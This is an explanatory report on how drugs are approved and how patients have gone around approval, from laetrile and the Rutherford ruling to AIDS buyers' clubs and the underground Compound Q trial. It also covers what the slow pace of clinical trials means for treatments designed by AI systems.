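# Unapproved treatments designed by AI: what past patient workarounds of drug regulation predict

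## How medicines are approved and how patients go around approval

Most countries forbid companies to sell a new medicine until a national regulator has examined the evidence that it is safe and works. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gathering the evidence takes about a decade, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Some patients use workarounds, which are ways, lawful or not, to get a treatment without waiting for its approval or paying the approved product's price. In the 1970s, people with cancer took laetrile, a compound made from apricot kernels. People with AIDS, and later hepatitis C, formed buyers' clubs, which help members obtain medicines they cannot get or afford through normal channels. Today, people inject peptides, short chains of amino acids, that they buy online as laboratory chemicals.

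Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now propose a new molecule, a personal vaccine or a dosing plan in days or weeks. Testing a medicine in people still takes years, so untested designs may pile up faster than anyone can try them.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug's developer, or sponsor, first tests the drug in cells and animals. Before giving it to people in the United States, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for developers, the application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the trial plan and any earlier results in humans. FDA has 30 days to review it and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, though it rarely does. If there is no hold, the product becomes an investigational drug, which is still unapproved but can lawfully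 be given to people in the trial.

Trials usually run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers find out how much of the drug the body tolerates and what its immediate side effects are. Phase 2 moves to patients with the disease and looks for signs of an effect, but its groups are too small to establish a benefit. That is the job of Phase 3, which is also large and long enough to reveal some of the rarer and slower harms. The table sets FDA's description beside pass rates for 2014 to 2023 from the industry database Citeline, which its parent company published in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

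| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that pass (FDA) | Drugs that pass (Citeline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 47% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 28% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% | 55% |

The two columns show drugs failing at different stages, but the overall share that are approved is nearly the same. In Citeline's data, 92% of the drugs that reach regulatory review pass it, so the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 is approved is 0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92, or 6.7% (about one in fifteen). FDA's undated percentages multiply to between 5.8% and 6.9%.

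Drugs have long failed at similar rates. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published figures going back to 1963 and found that 80 to 91% of drugs entering trials had failed. It attributes 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug was toxic, did too little or behaved badly in the body. Several of its authors belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and the paper argues for replacing it, but the failure rates it reports are, if anything, lower than the industry's own recent figures.

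The longest durations FDA gives for the three trial phases add up to less than seven years. But clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an executive of the trial contractor IQVIA. Much of the extra time passes between trials, while sponsors decide whether to continue and prepare the next study. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Finding patients is also slow, and average enrollment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

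Regulatory review is short by comparison. *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment* (Douglass, Pedrana and colleagues, 2018) reported that FDA took a median of 306 days, and the European Medicines Agency 383, to review drugs approved between 2011 and 2015. Under accelerated approval, FDA can approve some drugs earlier based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood marker that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Later trials must then confirm the benefit. Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale, partly through Phase 4 studies of several thousand patients.

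Other rich countries follow a similar sequence. In the European Union, national authorities permit the trials, the European Medicines Agency assesses the results and the European Commission authorizes the drug. Early trials start faster in Australia, where most need approval from an ethics committee but the sponsor only has to notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop a study. Teslo estimated in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Australian sites begin dosing about twice as fast as American ones, though she based this on informal interviews with industry leaders. Approval does not guarantee that patients can afford a drug. Australia approved the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in 2014 but did not subsidize it until 2016.

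### Ways around the route

**Off-label prescribing** means prescribing an approved drug for a purpose that the regulator has not reviewed. US doctors may legally do this because the FDA has traditionally regulated drugs and left the practice of medicine alone. The practice is common. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* reports that more than half of cancer drug use is off-label. The label gives no dose or warnings for the new use, so the doctor has to rely on other evidence.

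In **compounding**, a pharmacy prepares a medicine for individual patients without approval of the finished product. FDA's *FD&C Act Provisions that Apply to Human Drug Compounding* describes two legal forms. Under section 503A of the federal drug law, a licensed pharmacist or doctor may compound for a named patient with a prescription. Under section 503B, larger "outsourcing facilities" may also supply hospitals and clinics without individual prescriptions, but they must register with FDA, meet factory manufacturing standards and report adverse events. Ordinary compounding pharmacies have none of these three duties, which is one reason FDA considers compounded drugs riskier than approved ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* notes. Neither form permits routine copying of commercially available drugs.

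The compounding rules on ingredients matter most for AI-designed treatments. An ordinary pharmacy may use a substance only if it has an official quality standard in the US pharmacopeia or formulary, is a component of an approved drug, or is on a special FDA list. A newly designed molecule meets none of these conditions. FDA states that biological products, which include vaccines, antibodies and gene therapies, cannot lawfully be compounded at all. So compounding, which has supplied many patients with unapproved peptides, is legally closed to most of what AI systems design.

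**Personal importation** means bringing or mailing a small supply of a medicine into a country for one's own use. US law generally forbids this for prescription drugs, but it directs the health secretary to use discretion when a drug is plainly for personal use and poses no unreasonable risk, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Under FDA's *Personal Importation*, officials may be lenient about a drug for a serious condition if effective treatment is unavailable in the US and nobody is promoting the product to US residents. The supply should generally last no more than three months. This leniency gives US patients no legal right to import medicines, whereas patients in Australia, Italy and Switzerland are legally entitled to import one to three months of medication, Douglass and colleagues found.

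**Treatment abroad** is governed by the other country's rules, so a clinic there may lawfully offer treatments that no American clinic could sell. US import rules apply if the patient brings more of the drug home, although FDA counts it in the patient's favor if the drug continues a treatment begun abroad.

**Research-use-only sales** exploit a label meant for chemicals that laboratories may buy for experiments. Selling an unapproved product to treat or prevent disease breaks federal law, so gray-market sellers print "for research use only" on vials that their customers inject. *Peptides, explained*, from the public health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, describes the label as a way to sidestep the FDA's jurisdiction.

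The buyer of such a vial is conducting a **self-experiment**. US drug law mainly regulates people who make, import and sell medicines, and it generally does not punish an adult for taking a substance unless it is a controlled drug. Giving the substance to somebody else, however, can count as distribution or unlicensed medical practice. A self-experiment also has no ethics committee or control group, and often nobody records the result.

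### Three classes of evidence

Whether a patient gets a drug legally is a poor guide to how well the drug has been studied. An American who imports a generic hepatitis C drug may be breaking the law, even though large trials have shown that the drug works. With a valid prescription, a patient may legally receive a compounded product that hardly anyone has studied. Sorting past workarounds by the evidence on each treatment, rather than by legality, makes their benefits and harms easier to understand.

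The first category is *copies of proven drugs*, and generic hepatitis C antivirals are the clearest example. Douglass and colleagues report that generics imported into Australia cured patients at rates similar to the branded versions, which cure more than 95%. The main uncertainty with such a product is whether the package contains the right drug in the right amount and nothing harmful.

*Partly tested drugs* have been through some human trials but not all. Citeline's pass rates imply that a drug that has passed Phase 1 has roughly a 14% chance of eventual approval (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92), and one that has passed Phase 2 has about a 51% chance. These are averages over very different drugs. Companies also drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so a drug is somewhat more likely to work than to be approved. Still, a patient who takes a drug that has only passed Phase 1 is probably taking one that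 will fail.

The last class is *substances with little or no human evidence*. BPC-157, a peptide that people inject hoping to heal tendons, has shown promise in rats, but its only human studies are a few very small pilots, with no randomized trials, according to Your Local Epidemiologist. Some other peptides on sale may lack even animal data. The 6.7% figure is too high for this class because it covers drugs that had already passed animal testing and FDA's first review.

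Off-label use can put the same drug in more than one of these classes, because a drug may be proven for arthritis but untested for dementia. Its common side effects are already known, but nobody knows whether it helps with dementia.

### Therapies that AI designs and plans that AI writes

People use the term "AI drug" for different things. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a cohort in which most companies had used AI to design a molecule against a known biological target. Others had used it to find the target, and a few had used it only to choose which disease or group of patients to treat. In those few cases, AI may have had no role in designing the molecule.

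An *AI-designed therapy* is a new molecule, sequence or construct designed largely by an AI system, such as rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring. Somebody has to manufacture it before anyone can take it, and at first there is no evidence of how it affects people. An *AI-generated protocol* is a treatment plan written by an AI system, and it may use only existing substances. A patient may need only a cooperative doctor and an ordinary pharmacy to follow one. A protocol can seem better tested than it is, because every drug in it may be proven even though nobody has ever tried the combination.

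### Why faster design lengthens the queue

Santoro (2026), a critic of the investment boom in AI drug discovery, reports that Insilico now takes about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a finished drug candidate, work that used to take four to six years. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated that future systems could speed up the mental tasks of biomedical research by up to 100 times and the physical tasks by up to 25 times, compared with about twofold for the systems of the time. They added that biology may severely limit these gains because some steps cannot be sped up.

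Suppose designers produce D candidates a year that are ready for human testing, and clinics can start testing T of them a year. The queue then grows by D − T each year, and the newest candidate waits a number of years equal to the queue's length divided by T. The table starts with an empty queue and fixes T at 1,000. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Candidates ready per year | Queue after 5 years | Wait for the newest candidate |
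|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | None |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 45,000 | 45 years |

In every row, 1,000 trial starts a year lead to about 67 approvals at a 6.7% success rate, however many designs are waiting to be tested.

Sponsors pick the most promising candidates to test rather than taking them in order of arrival, so if AI improves the designs or the selection, the same clinics will produce more medicines. There is some evidence of this. Roland reports that in a small cohort, 75% of AI-enabled programs at small companies passed Phase 1, well above comparable programs, but their Phase 2 results were only on par. A higher Phase 1 pass rate also sends more drugs into Phase 2. If 75% of 1,000 drugs pass instead of Citeline's 47%, Phase 2 has to absorb 750 drugs instead of 470.

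Could drugs become so good that trials turn into a formality? Teslo argues that they could not, because a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate things. Her example is osteoporosis, where a reliable rat model helps companies choose good candidates and about 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed. Those trials still enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, since researchers have to wait for enough bones to break. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. I would not be surprised

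 if, as she expects, money for AI-designed drugs went mainly to diseases such as cancer, where results come sooner.

Simpler rules or better recruitment could raise trial capacity, but recent figures do not show that happening. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, counted 4,364 completed industry trials in 2025, down 11% from 4,903 the year before, though a US government shutdown may have delayed some records. Money alone may not raise capacity, because trials need volunteers, whose supply *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls "inherently limited".

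Industry data do not yet show a surge in drug candidates. Lloyd (2026), in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, counted 4,488 new candidates in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024. In January 2026 there were 10,929 drugs in preclinical development, against 4,061 in Phase 1, 3,913 in Phase 2 and 1,478 in Phase 3. The preclinical total had fallen by 14% in a year, mostly because the database's editors removed inactive projects. The lengthening queue is therefore still a prediction based on arithmetic. The count includes only drugs that companies have disclosed, so it would miss a sequence that a patient had generated at home.

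## 1962 to 1984: proof of effectiveness becomes law, and laetrile defies it

Most of the testing that FDA demands today became compulsory only in 1962. Until then, a 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it after sixty days unless FDA objected. FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked. Companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision, and the doctors did not have to tell patients that the drugs were experimental.

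Doctors in 46 countries prescribed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, judged that its maker had not tested it properly. But about 20,000 Americans received it as an investigational drug, including 624 who were reportedly pregnant, and ten babies had deformities, according to *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 account by the political scientist Seidman.

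Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962. Sponsors now had to file their plans with FDA before testing a drug in people, and they needed the subjects' consent. To sell the drug, they had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it did what they claimed. FDA's failure to object no longer counted as approval. The effectiveness requirement went beyond the problem thalidomide had exposed, since that drug worked as a sedative but was dangerous.

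Drug applications became much longer. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968. FDA also reviewed the drugs that had entered the market before 1962. By 1984 it had classed 2,225 of these products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, nearly a third of those it had ruled on.

### The claim for laetrile

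Laetrile is a purified or modified form of amygdalin, a plant compound that releases cyanide when certain enzymes break it down. Ernst Krebs Sr., a doctor, proposed in the 1920s that amygdalin could kill cancer cells. His son revised the theory at least twice, according to the review *Unproven methods of cancer management. Laetrile* (1991). In one version, tumors contain more of an enzyme that frees cyanide and less of one that neutralizes it, so the cyanide kills the tumor and spares healthy tissue. In another, cancer is a vitamin deficiency and laetrile is the missing "vitamin B-17".

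The first version had some basis. According to the National Cancer Institute's summary of the evidence, some experiments show that tumors and normal tissue differ in these enzymes. But in two animal studies that the institute sponsored, published in 1975, none of the cancers responded to amygdalin at any dose. As for the second version, nobody has shown that the body needs laetrile.

In 1970 a foundation that supported laetrile asked FDA for permission to test it in people. FDA agreed, then reversed itself, citing poor animal results and doubts about the study plan. Supporters saw the reversal as a government attempt to suppress a cure, and demand for access grew. By 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken laetrile. This is a rough cumulative total, but it is large compared with the about 90,000 cancer patients who joined official experimental programs in 1977.

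Seventeen states had legalized laetrile by the time the Supreme Court considered it, and 14 others had rejected similar bills. The National Cancer Institute counts more than 20 states that legalized it over the decade. These laws covered prescription and use within a state, while FDA still controlled shipments across state lines. The same limit applies to the state laws of 2025 and 2026 on experimental treatments. Most laetrile came from Mexico. Chemists who examined samples found wrong labels and bacterial contamination, so patients could not be sure they were getting the product they had chosen.

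### The Supreme Court refuses an exception for the dying

Terminally ill patients and their spouses sued the government in 1975 to stop it from interfering with laetrile shipments. A federal court in Oklahoma ordered officials to let one patient buy the drug, then issued similar orders for others who swore that they too were terminally ill, so the lawsuit itself became a workaround. In 1978 an appeals court went further, holding that safety and effectiveness had "no reasonable application" to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment.

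The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 1979. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979), in *U.S. v. Rutherford*, found no exception for the dying in the statute and explained why Congress might not have wanted one. A drug need not cure anyone to be effective, since it may prolong life or reduce pain, and researchers can test for both in dying patients. A drug is safe if its likely benefit justifies its risk, a standard that makes sense for any patient. Even a harmless substance becomes dangerous when someone takes it instead of a treatment that works. Doctors often cannot tell that a patient is terminally ill until the patient has died.

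Marshall also worried that the appeals court's reasoning would apply to every drug, however toxic. He listed cancer "cures" that earlier entrepreneurs had advertised, including turpentine liniment, colored floodlamps and a paste of glycerin and limburger cheese. He wrote that any exemption would have to come from Congress. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution protects a right to take laetrile and sent that question back to the lower court.

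### The 1982 trial

The National Cancer Institute had meanwhile asked practitioners for records of patients who seemed to have benefited. It received 93 cases, 67 of them with usable documentation. Cancer specialists who did not know which patients had taken laetrile judged that two of the laetrile patients had responded completely and four partially. This was weak evidence, because practitioners had picked their best cases from tens of thousands of users, but the institute thought it enough to justify trials. In a preliminary trial with six patients, laetrile caused little toxicity, but two who ate raw almonds, which help release cyanide from laetrile, developed symptoms of poisoning.

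*A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* (Moertel, Fleming and colleagues, 1982) then tested the drug on 178 patients, most with breast, colon or lung cancer. The design gave laetrile a fair chance. The patients were in good general condition and had taken no other cancer treatment for at least a month. The institute checked the drug's purity. Patients received three weeks of injections, then oral treatment, along with the diet, vitamins and enzymes that laetrile practitioners recommended.

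Of the 175 patients whom the researchers could evaluate, one responded, with a stomach cancer that shrank partially for ten weeks. The cancer had measurably grown in 54% of patients by the end of the injections, and it had progressed in all patients seven months later. A fifth said their symptoms had eased at some point, though for most the relief did not last. Blood cyanide stayed normal after injections but rose after oral treatment, because gut bacteria release the poison. Several patients had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood levels close to lethal.

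The trial had no control group, so it could not have detected a slight slowing of the disease, but it could easily rule out the dramatic results that supporters described. If laetrile shrank tumors in even 5% of such patients, a result this poor would occur about once in 800 trials. Nobody has run a better test since. According to CAM Cancer, a 2015 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical trials, found no randomized studies.

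Changes in demand are harder to establish. The National Cancer Institute reports that use "greatly diminished" and credits the Supreme Court's support for the ban on interstate shipment, but it gives no user numbers after 1978. The ruling restricted supply and the trial three years later weakened belief in laetrile. Without yearly figures, nobody can separate the two effects. Some demand remained, and clinics, mainly in Mexico, went on offering laetrile. In 2005, doctors described life-threatening cyanide poisoning in a patient who had combined amygdalin with vitamin C. Laetrile's greatest harm may have been the deaths of people who chose it over treatment that could have helped them, but there is no count of those deaths.

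### The economists' case against delay

While laetrile's supporters fought FDA in court, economists criticized the 1962 amendments for keeping out drugs that worked. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs based on compounds nobody had marketed before) in the United States between 1957 and 1961, and 76 between 1967 and 1971. By 1976 developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group.

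Sam Peltzman, an economist of the Chicago school, published the best-known analysis in 1973. He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier prescription numbers and spending on doctors. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, projected it forward, and attributed the whole gap between the projected and actual numbers to the amendments.

Peltzman also estimated how much money the law had saved people by keeping ineffective drugs off the market. He reasoned that if false claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. But demand four years after launch was much the same as at the start, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Seidman summarizes the estimates as a saving of about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. Against this were yearly losses of $300–400 million from fewer drugs and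 less information and $50 million from weaker competition, which left consumers with a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

These figures measure only money, and Peltzman was more tentative about the effect on lives. He thought the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance, but he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs.

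William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, made a more concrete case by comparing the drugs available in America and Britain from 1962 to 1971. Britain had many that America lacked, a gap that critics called the "drug lag". Two were heart drugs that some patients with asthma could take when the American alternative was unsafe for them, though doctors in Britain later discovered other side effects. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious. The FDA told senators in 1973 that Americans were missing nothing important, but the head of its drug bureau retracted this the following year. Unlike Peltzman, who wanted the amendments repealed, Wardell favored releasing drugs earlier and monitoring them closely.

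### A worked example

Suppose a new drug for a fatal disease would save 1,000 lives a year if it is good. Delaying a good drug for two more years of trials would then result in 2,000 deaths. If the drug is bad, it causes 500 deaths a year, by poisoning people or by drawing them away from a treatment that works. Doctors take four years to notice, so releasing a bad drug also results in 2,000 deaths. Patients with no other treatment have less to lose, so suppose that a bad drug causes only 100 deaths a year among them, or 400 in all.

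The table multiplies these invented losses by the chances of approval, based on Citeline's pass rates. It uses the chances of approval as a stand-in for the chance that the drug is good.

| Evidence so far | Chance the drug is good | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from release now, if another treatment exists | Expected deaths from release now, if none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
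| Ready for Phase 1 | 6.7% | 134 | 1,866 | 373 |
| Passed Phase 1 | 14% | 280 | 1,720 | 344 |
| Passed Phase 2 | 51% | 1,020 | 980 | 196 |

Where another treatment exists, releasing the drug after Phase 1 leads to six times as many deaths as waiting, while releasing it after Phase 2 leads to nearly the same number. Compared with waiting, patients with no alternative do much better if the drug is released after Phase 2, but slightly worse if it is released after Phase 1. Laetrile, which had already failed in animals, had worse odds than anything in the table.

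Politicians give more weight to deaths caused by a bad drug than to deaths caused by waiting for a good one. The victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, but the family of someone who died waiting may never learn that a drug could have helped. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. This imbalance gives officials a reason to delay a drug even when approving it would probably save more lives.

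### Replies to Peltzman

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything that changed after 1962. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious, safety testing had become more sophisticated, and researchers may already have found the easiest drugs. To separate the law's effect from these other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that US regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They deliberately chose assumptions that favored a low estimate, so the law was clearly expensive, but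 Peltzman had no good grounds for attributing the entire decline to it.

His evidence on useless drugs is weaker still. Steady sales are evidence of effectiveness only if doctors can tell when a drug does not work, and a doctor who treats a few dozen patients without a control group often cannot. Expert ratings gave Peltzman some support, suggesting that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective. FDA's figure was nearly a third, but it covered older products of all kinds, so the two are not directly comparable.

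Mulligan (2021), who is more sympathetic to Peltzman, points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that both sides had left out the potentially unsafe or ineffective treatments that many people take outside FDA's control while they wait for an approved drug. Delays in approval may therefore cause some of the harm from workarounds. This argument does not fit laetrile well, since no trial, however quick, would have made it a useful drug, but an earlier trial might have persuaded some patients to avoid it.

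### A right to self-medicate

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, argues that patients should be free to take unapproved drugs even if many choose badly. In a 2017 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, she starts from informed consent, the rule that doctors may not treat a competent adult without permission. Patients may refuse treatment that would save their lives, so Flanigan sees no good reason why they should need an official's permission to take a risky drug. Experts know more about a drug's effects, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the patient values. She adds that patients can consent to the dangers of an unapproved drug but do not consent to dying while regulators deliberate.

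Under her proposal, FDA would certify which drugs have passed its tests but would not stop people from buying others. Insurers could refuse to pay for uncertified drugs. She makes exceptions for antibiotics and vaccines, where one person's choice can endanger others. She argues that officials who enforce the present rules kill patients. In a review of her book, *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Anomaly doubts this, because traffic laws and building codes also lead to some people dying and others living. He suggests comparing whole systems by their results.

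Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist at New York University, replied in the debate that many patients lack the information they need to give consent. Many people with cancer do not know whether their disease is curable or why they are having chemotherapy. She thinks that leaving them to make the choice alone amounts to abandoning them. She would rather regulators ask patient groups which risks they accept, as FDA did before its 2015 approval of a weight-loss implant that had missed its target in a trial.

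Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, raised the objection most relevant to laetrile: nobody can be informed about a drug's risks until researchers have tested it on many people, and companies have little reason to pay for such tests if they can sell without them. Flanigan could answer that insurers and cautious buyers would still demand certification, but laetrile's buyers did not, even though the FDA had publicly found no adequate evidence for the drug. Only 67 usable case records came from the more than 70,000 people who took it, and it took a trial of 178 patients to show that it did not work.

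## 1985 to 1992: AIDS buyers' clubs and underground trials

Unlike laetrile's supporters, who defended one product for decades, people with AIDS moved quickly from one product to the next, and some tried to find out for themselves which ones worked. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that by August 1987 more than 37,000 people had developed AIDS and nearly 22,000 had died. The antiviral drug AZT cost about $10,000 a year, and many patients could not tolerate its side effects.

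The underground trade began in Mexico, where pharmacies sold ribavirin, a supposed antiviral, and isoprinosine, a supposed immune booster, over the counter. Californians drove to Tijuana to buy them. People who lived too far away pooled their money and sent somebody, according to a 1992 speech by Lyle Chan, who then ran Sydney's buyers' club (reprinted in *Day Of The Hivid*, 2024). American Journalism Review reports that two Californian activists, Martin Delaney and James Corti, separately smuggled both drugs across the border and distributed them at cost. Delaney also founded Project Inform, a San Francisco group that shared information about treatments.

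### How the clubs worked

By the end of 1991, more than a dozen American clubs were serving about 10,000 clients from small offices, storefronts and lofts, according to The Seattle Times' *The Fight Against Aids* (1991). They included the PWA ("people with AIDS") Health Group in New York and the Healing Alternatives Foundation in San Francisco. The clubs grew out of the AIDS activist movement. Most followed a code, written by the Fort Lauderdale club, that included supplying products at the "lowest possible cost", according to Grinnell College's *Managing Your Own Survival*.

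Foreign regulators had already approved much of what the clubs sold, so these drugs were much less risky than the experimental products people remember the clubs for. Derek Hodel, who ran the New York club, said that drugs approved in Europe but not in the United States made up about 90% of its business. One was fluconazole, which treats an often fatal fungal meningitis. It was already on sale in four European countries when activists set up a network to import it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Set to Import AIDS Drugs That Are Not Approved by FDA*.

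Demand for an experimental product usually followed news from a laboratory or a conference. Patients wanted dextran sulfate, which Japanese pharmacies sold over the counter, after a report that it stopped HIV from infecting cells. A report by the virologist Robert Gallo set off a search for AL-721, a mixture of fats. No country had licensed it, so club operators made their own from egg lipids with ordinary kitchen equipment.

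Some clubs took precautions when supplying drugs. The New York club asked buyers of ddC, an experimental antiviral, for a doctor's written consent, and the San Francisco club told callers in a telephone message that it tested all its ddC for content and purity. Chan gave each Sydney client an information leaflet and two consent forms, one to sign with a doctor and one with the club. His club served more than 700 people, with prescriptions from 61 doctors. These precautions could help identify bad batches and uninformed buyers, but could not establish whether a drug worked.

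### Why the FDA tolerated them

FDA had fought to keep laetrile out of the country, and the Supreme Court had upheld its power to do so. But in 1988 its commissioner told a gay and lesbian health conference that patients could import unapproved drugs for their own use, in person or by mail. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) lists the conditions. Patients could import at most a three-month supply, which is still the limit. They could not distribute the drug commercially, and they had to name an American doctor who would supervise the treatment.

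The policy applied to every disease. It excluded some 40 products that FDA already considered fraudulent or dangerous, according to Mother Earth News' *Foreign Mail Order Drugs*, and the agency could cancel it at any time. The commissioner had announced how FDA would use its enforcement powers, without changing any law or regulation.

Edgar and Rothman, both professors at Columbia University, give practical reasons for the retreat. Most cancer patients had plausible alternatives to laetrile, whereas doctors had only a handful of approved treatments for AIDS. Border officials could not stop determined activists from traveling abroad and returning with drugs. By requiring a doctor's involvement, FDA kept some influence over how patients used the drugs, and it could still pursue commercial sellers. When a Canadian company announced plans to cut its price for dextran sulfate and make it easier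 to order by mail from the United States, FDA immediately blocked it. Even so, Edgar and Rothman thought FDA had surrendered its role of certifying that drugs were safe.

FDA was also under political pressure. Activists had occupied desks at its headquarters, and William Vodra, a former chief counsel for drugs at the agency, said in a 1990 television program that he thought it was "intimidated by the AIDS community" (transcript in Frontline's *the trial of compound q*).

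In May 1993 the FDA wrote to all the clubs it knew of. Wykoff (1993), the agency's AIDS coordinator, told Congress that the FDA had objected to treatment without a doctor's active oversight, to commercial promotion, and to products from unknown manufacturers. He spoke of giving patients "truly promising" drugs, but none of the three objections depended on the strength of the evidence for a drug. A nonprofit club that worked with doctors could therefore go on supplying ineffective drugs.

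### Which products worked

| Product | Evidence when patients took it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Ribavirin with isoprinosine | A theory that an antiviral and an immune booster would work together | Discredited |
| AL-721 | Early laboratory research | Discredited |
| Dextran sulfate | Laboratory research | Discredited |
| Compound Q | Laboratory research | Lowered the amount of virus but did not significantly slow the disease |
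| ddC | Phase 1 complete, Phase 2 under way | Approved in 1992, withdrawn about 15 years later |

The verdicts in the first three rows come from Chan, who had no reason to belittle the drugs that clubs supplied. A patient who lined up at the New York club for frozen egg lipids and German enzyme pills recalled in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that "they didn't work". Dextran sulfate could also do harm. When government-funded researchers gave it by vein in a small study, every patient had a drop in platelets, the cells that help blood clot, according to the trial listing on DecenTrialz.

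Of the five treatments, ddC was the only one that had completed Phase 1 for HIV before the clubs' clients took it, and the only one that became an approved HIV drug, though five treatments are too few to establish a rule. Chan chose ddC partly because it had completed Phase 1. Its side effects were known, and it belonged to the same chemical family as AZT. He would not recommend Compound Q in the same way because it was potentially more toxic.

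### Project Inform tests Compound Q

In April 1989 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco announced that in the test tube, Compound Q killed HIV-infected cells and spared healthy ones. The drug is trichosanthin, a protein from the root of a Chinese cucumber, and doctors in China had used it to induce abortions and treat cancer. Patients were soon "injecting themselves in their kitchens", the immunologist Alan Levin said in Time's *Guerrilla Drug Trials*. San Francisco General Hospital started an official Phase 1 trial, but the trial began with very low doses and would take at least 18 months.

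Delaney decided to run a faster trial without the FDA's approval. Corti shipped 400 doses from China. Project Inform asked Genelabs, which made the drug for the official trial, to test samples and confirm that the two products were identical, but did not tell the company why. A group of doctors based their plan on an official trial of a similar drug.

Delaney then gave the drug to patients outside the doctor's office, because the law barred doctors from supplying it for an unapproved trial. The organizers argued that patients were importing it for their own use. Jere Goyan, a former FDA commissioner, called this "a very frail argument" in the Los Angeles Times article *FDA Probes Underground Testing of AIDS Drug*.

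Fifty-one men who had not responded to AZT and other conventional treatments took part in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. The organizers asked them to stop all other drugs so that the results would be easier to interpret. Each man stated on videotape, in front of a lawyer and a witness, that he was joining voluntarily. The infusions began in late May 1989 and ran over three weeks. Time reported that some patients received up to 17 times the dose in the official trial.

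The early blood tests excited the doctors. One patient's white cell count rose by about 35% in 12 hours, and Levin said that if the drug worked, every American with HIV should have it by the end of the year. A week later, he reported that the counts of all the first patients had at least doubled. After the second infusion, one man became confused and struggled to find words, and another developed a high fever and had trouble walking.

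Levin wanted to stop, but Delaney was inclined to continue, arguing that the blood tests showed benefits and no harm. Levin replied, "I just see the evidence of harm walking through the door." Frontline reported that the two men who had fallen ill stopped treatment and the trial went on with healthier patients.

In June a patient who had fallen into a coma after taking the drug seemed to be recovering, but he vomited in his sleep and suffocated. San Francisco's medical examiner attributed the death to AIDS. Larry Waites, one of the trial's doctors, called the death a complication of recovering from the coma but said the researchers did not count it as a side effect. The death made the trial public, and Project Inform suspended it. Two other volunteers had died before Time published its account. Levin thought one of the San Francisco deaths was indirectly related to the drug.

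The FDA opened an investigation and in August told Delaney to stop unapproved experiments, but offered to help him design authorized ones, Deseret News reported. Accounts differ on when the agency learned of the trial. Delaney said he had told several officials beforehand and none had objected, while an FDA spokesman said the agency heard about it well after it began. According to Frontline, the agency knew almost from the start.

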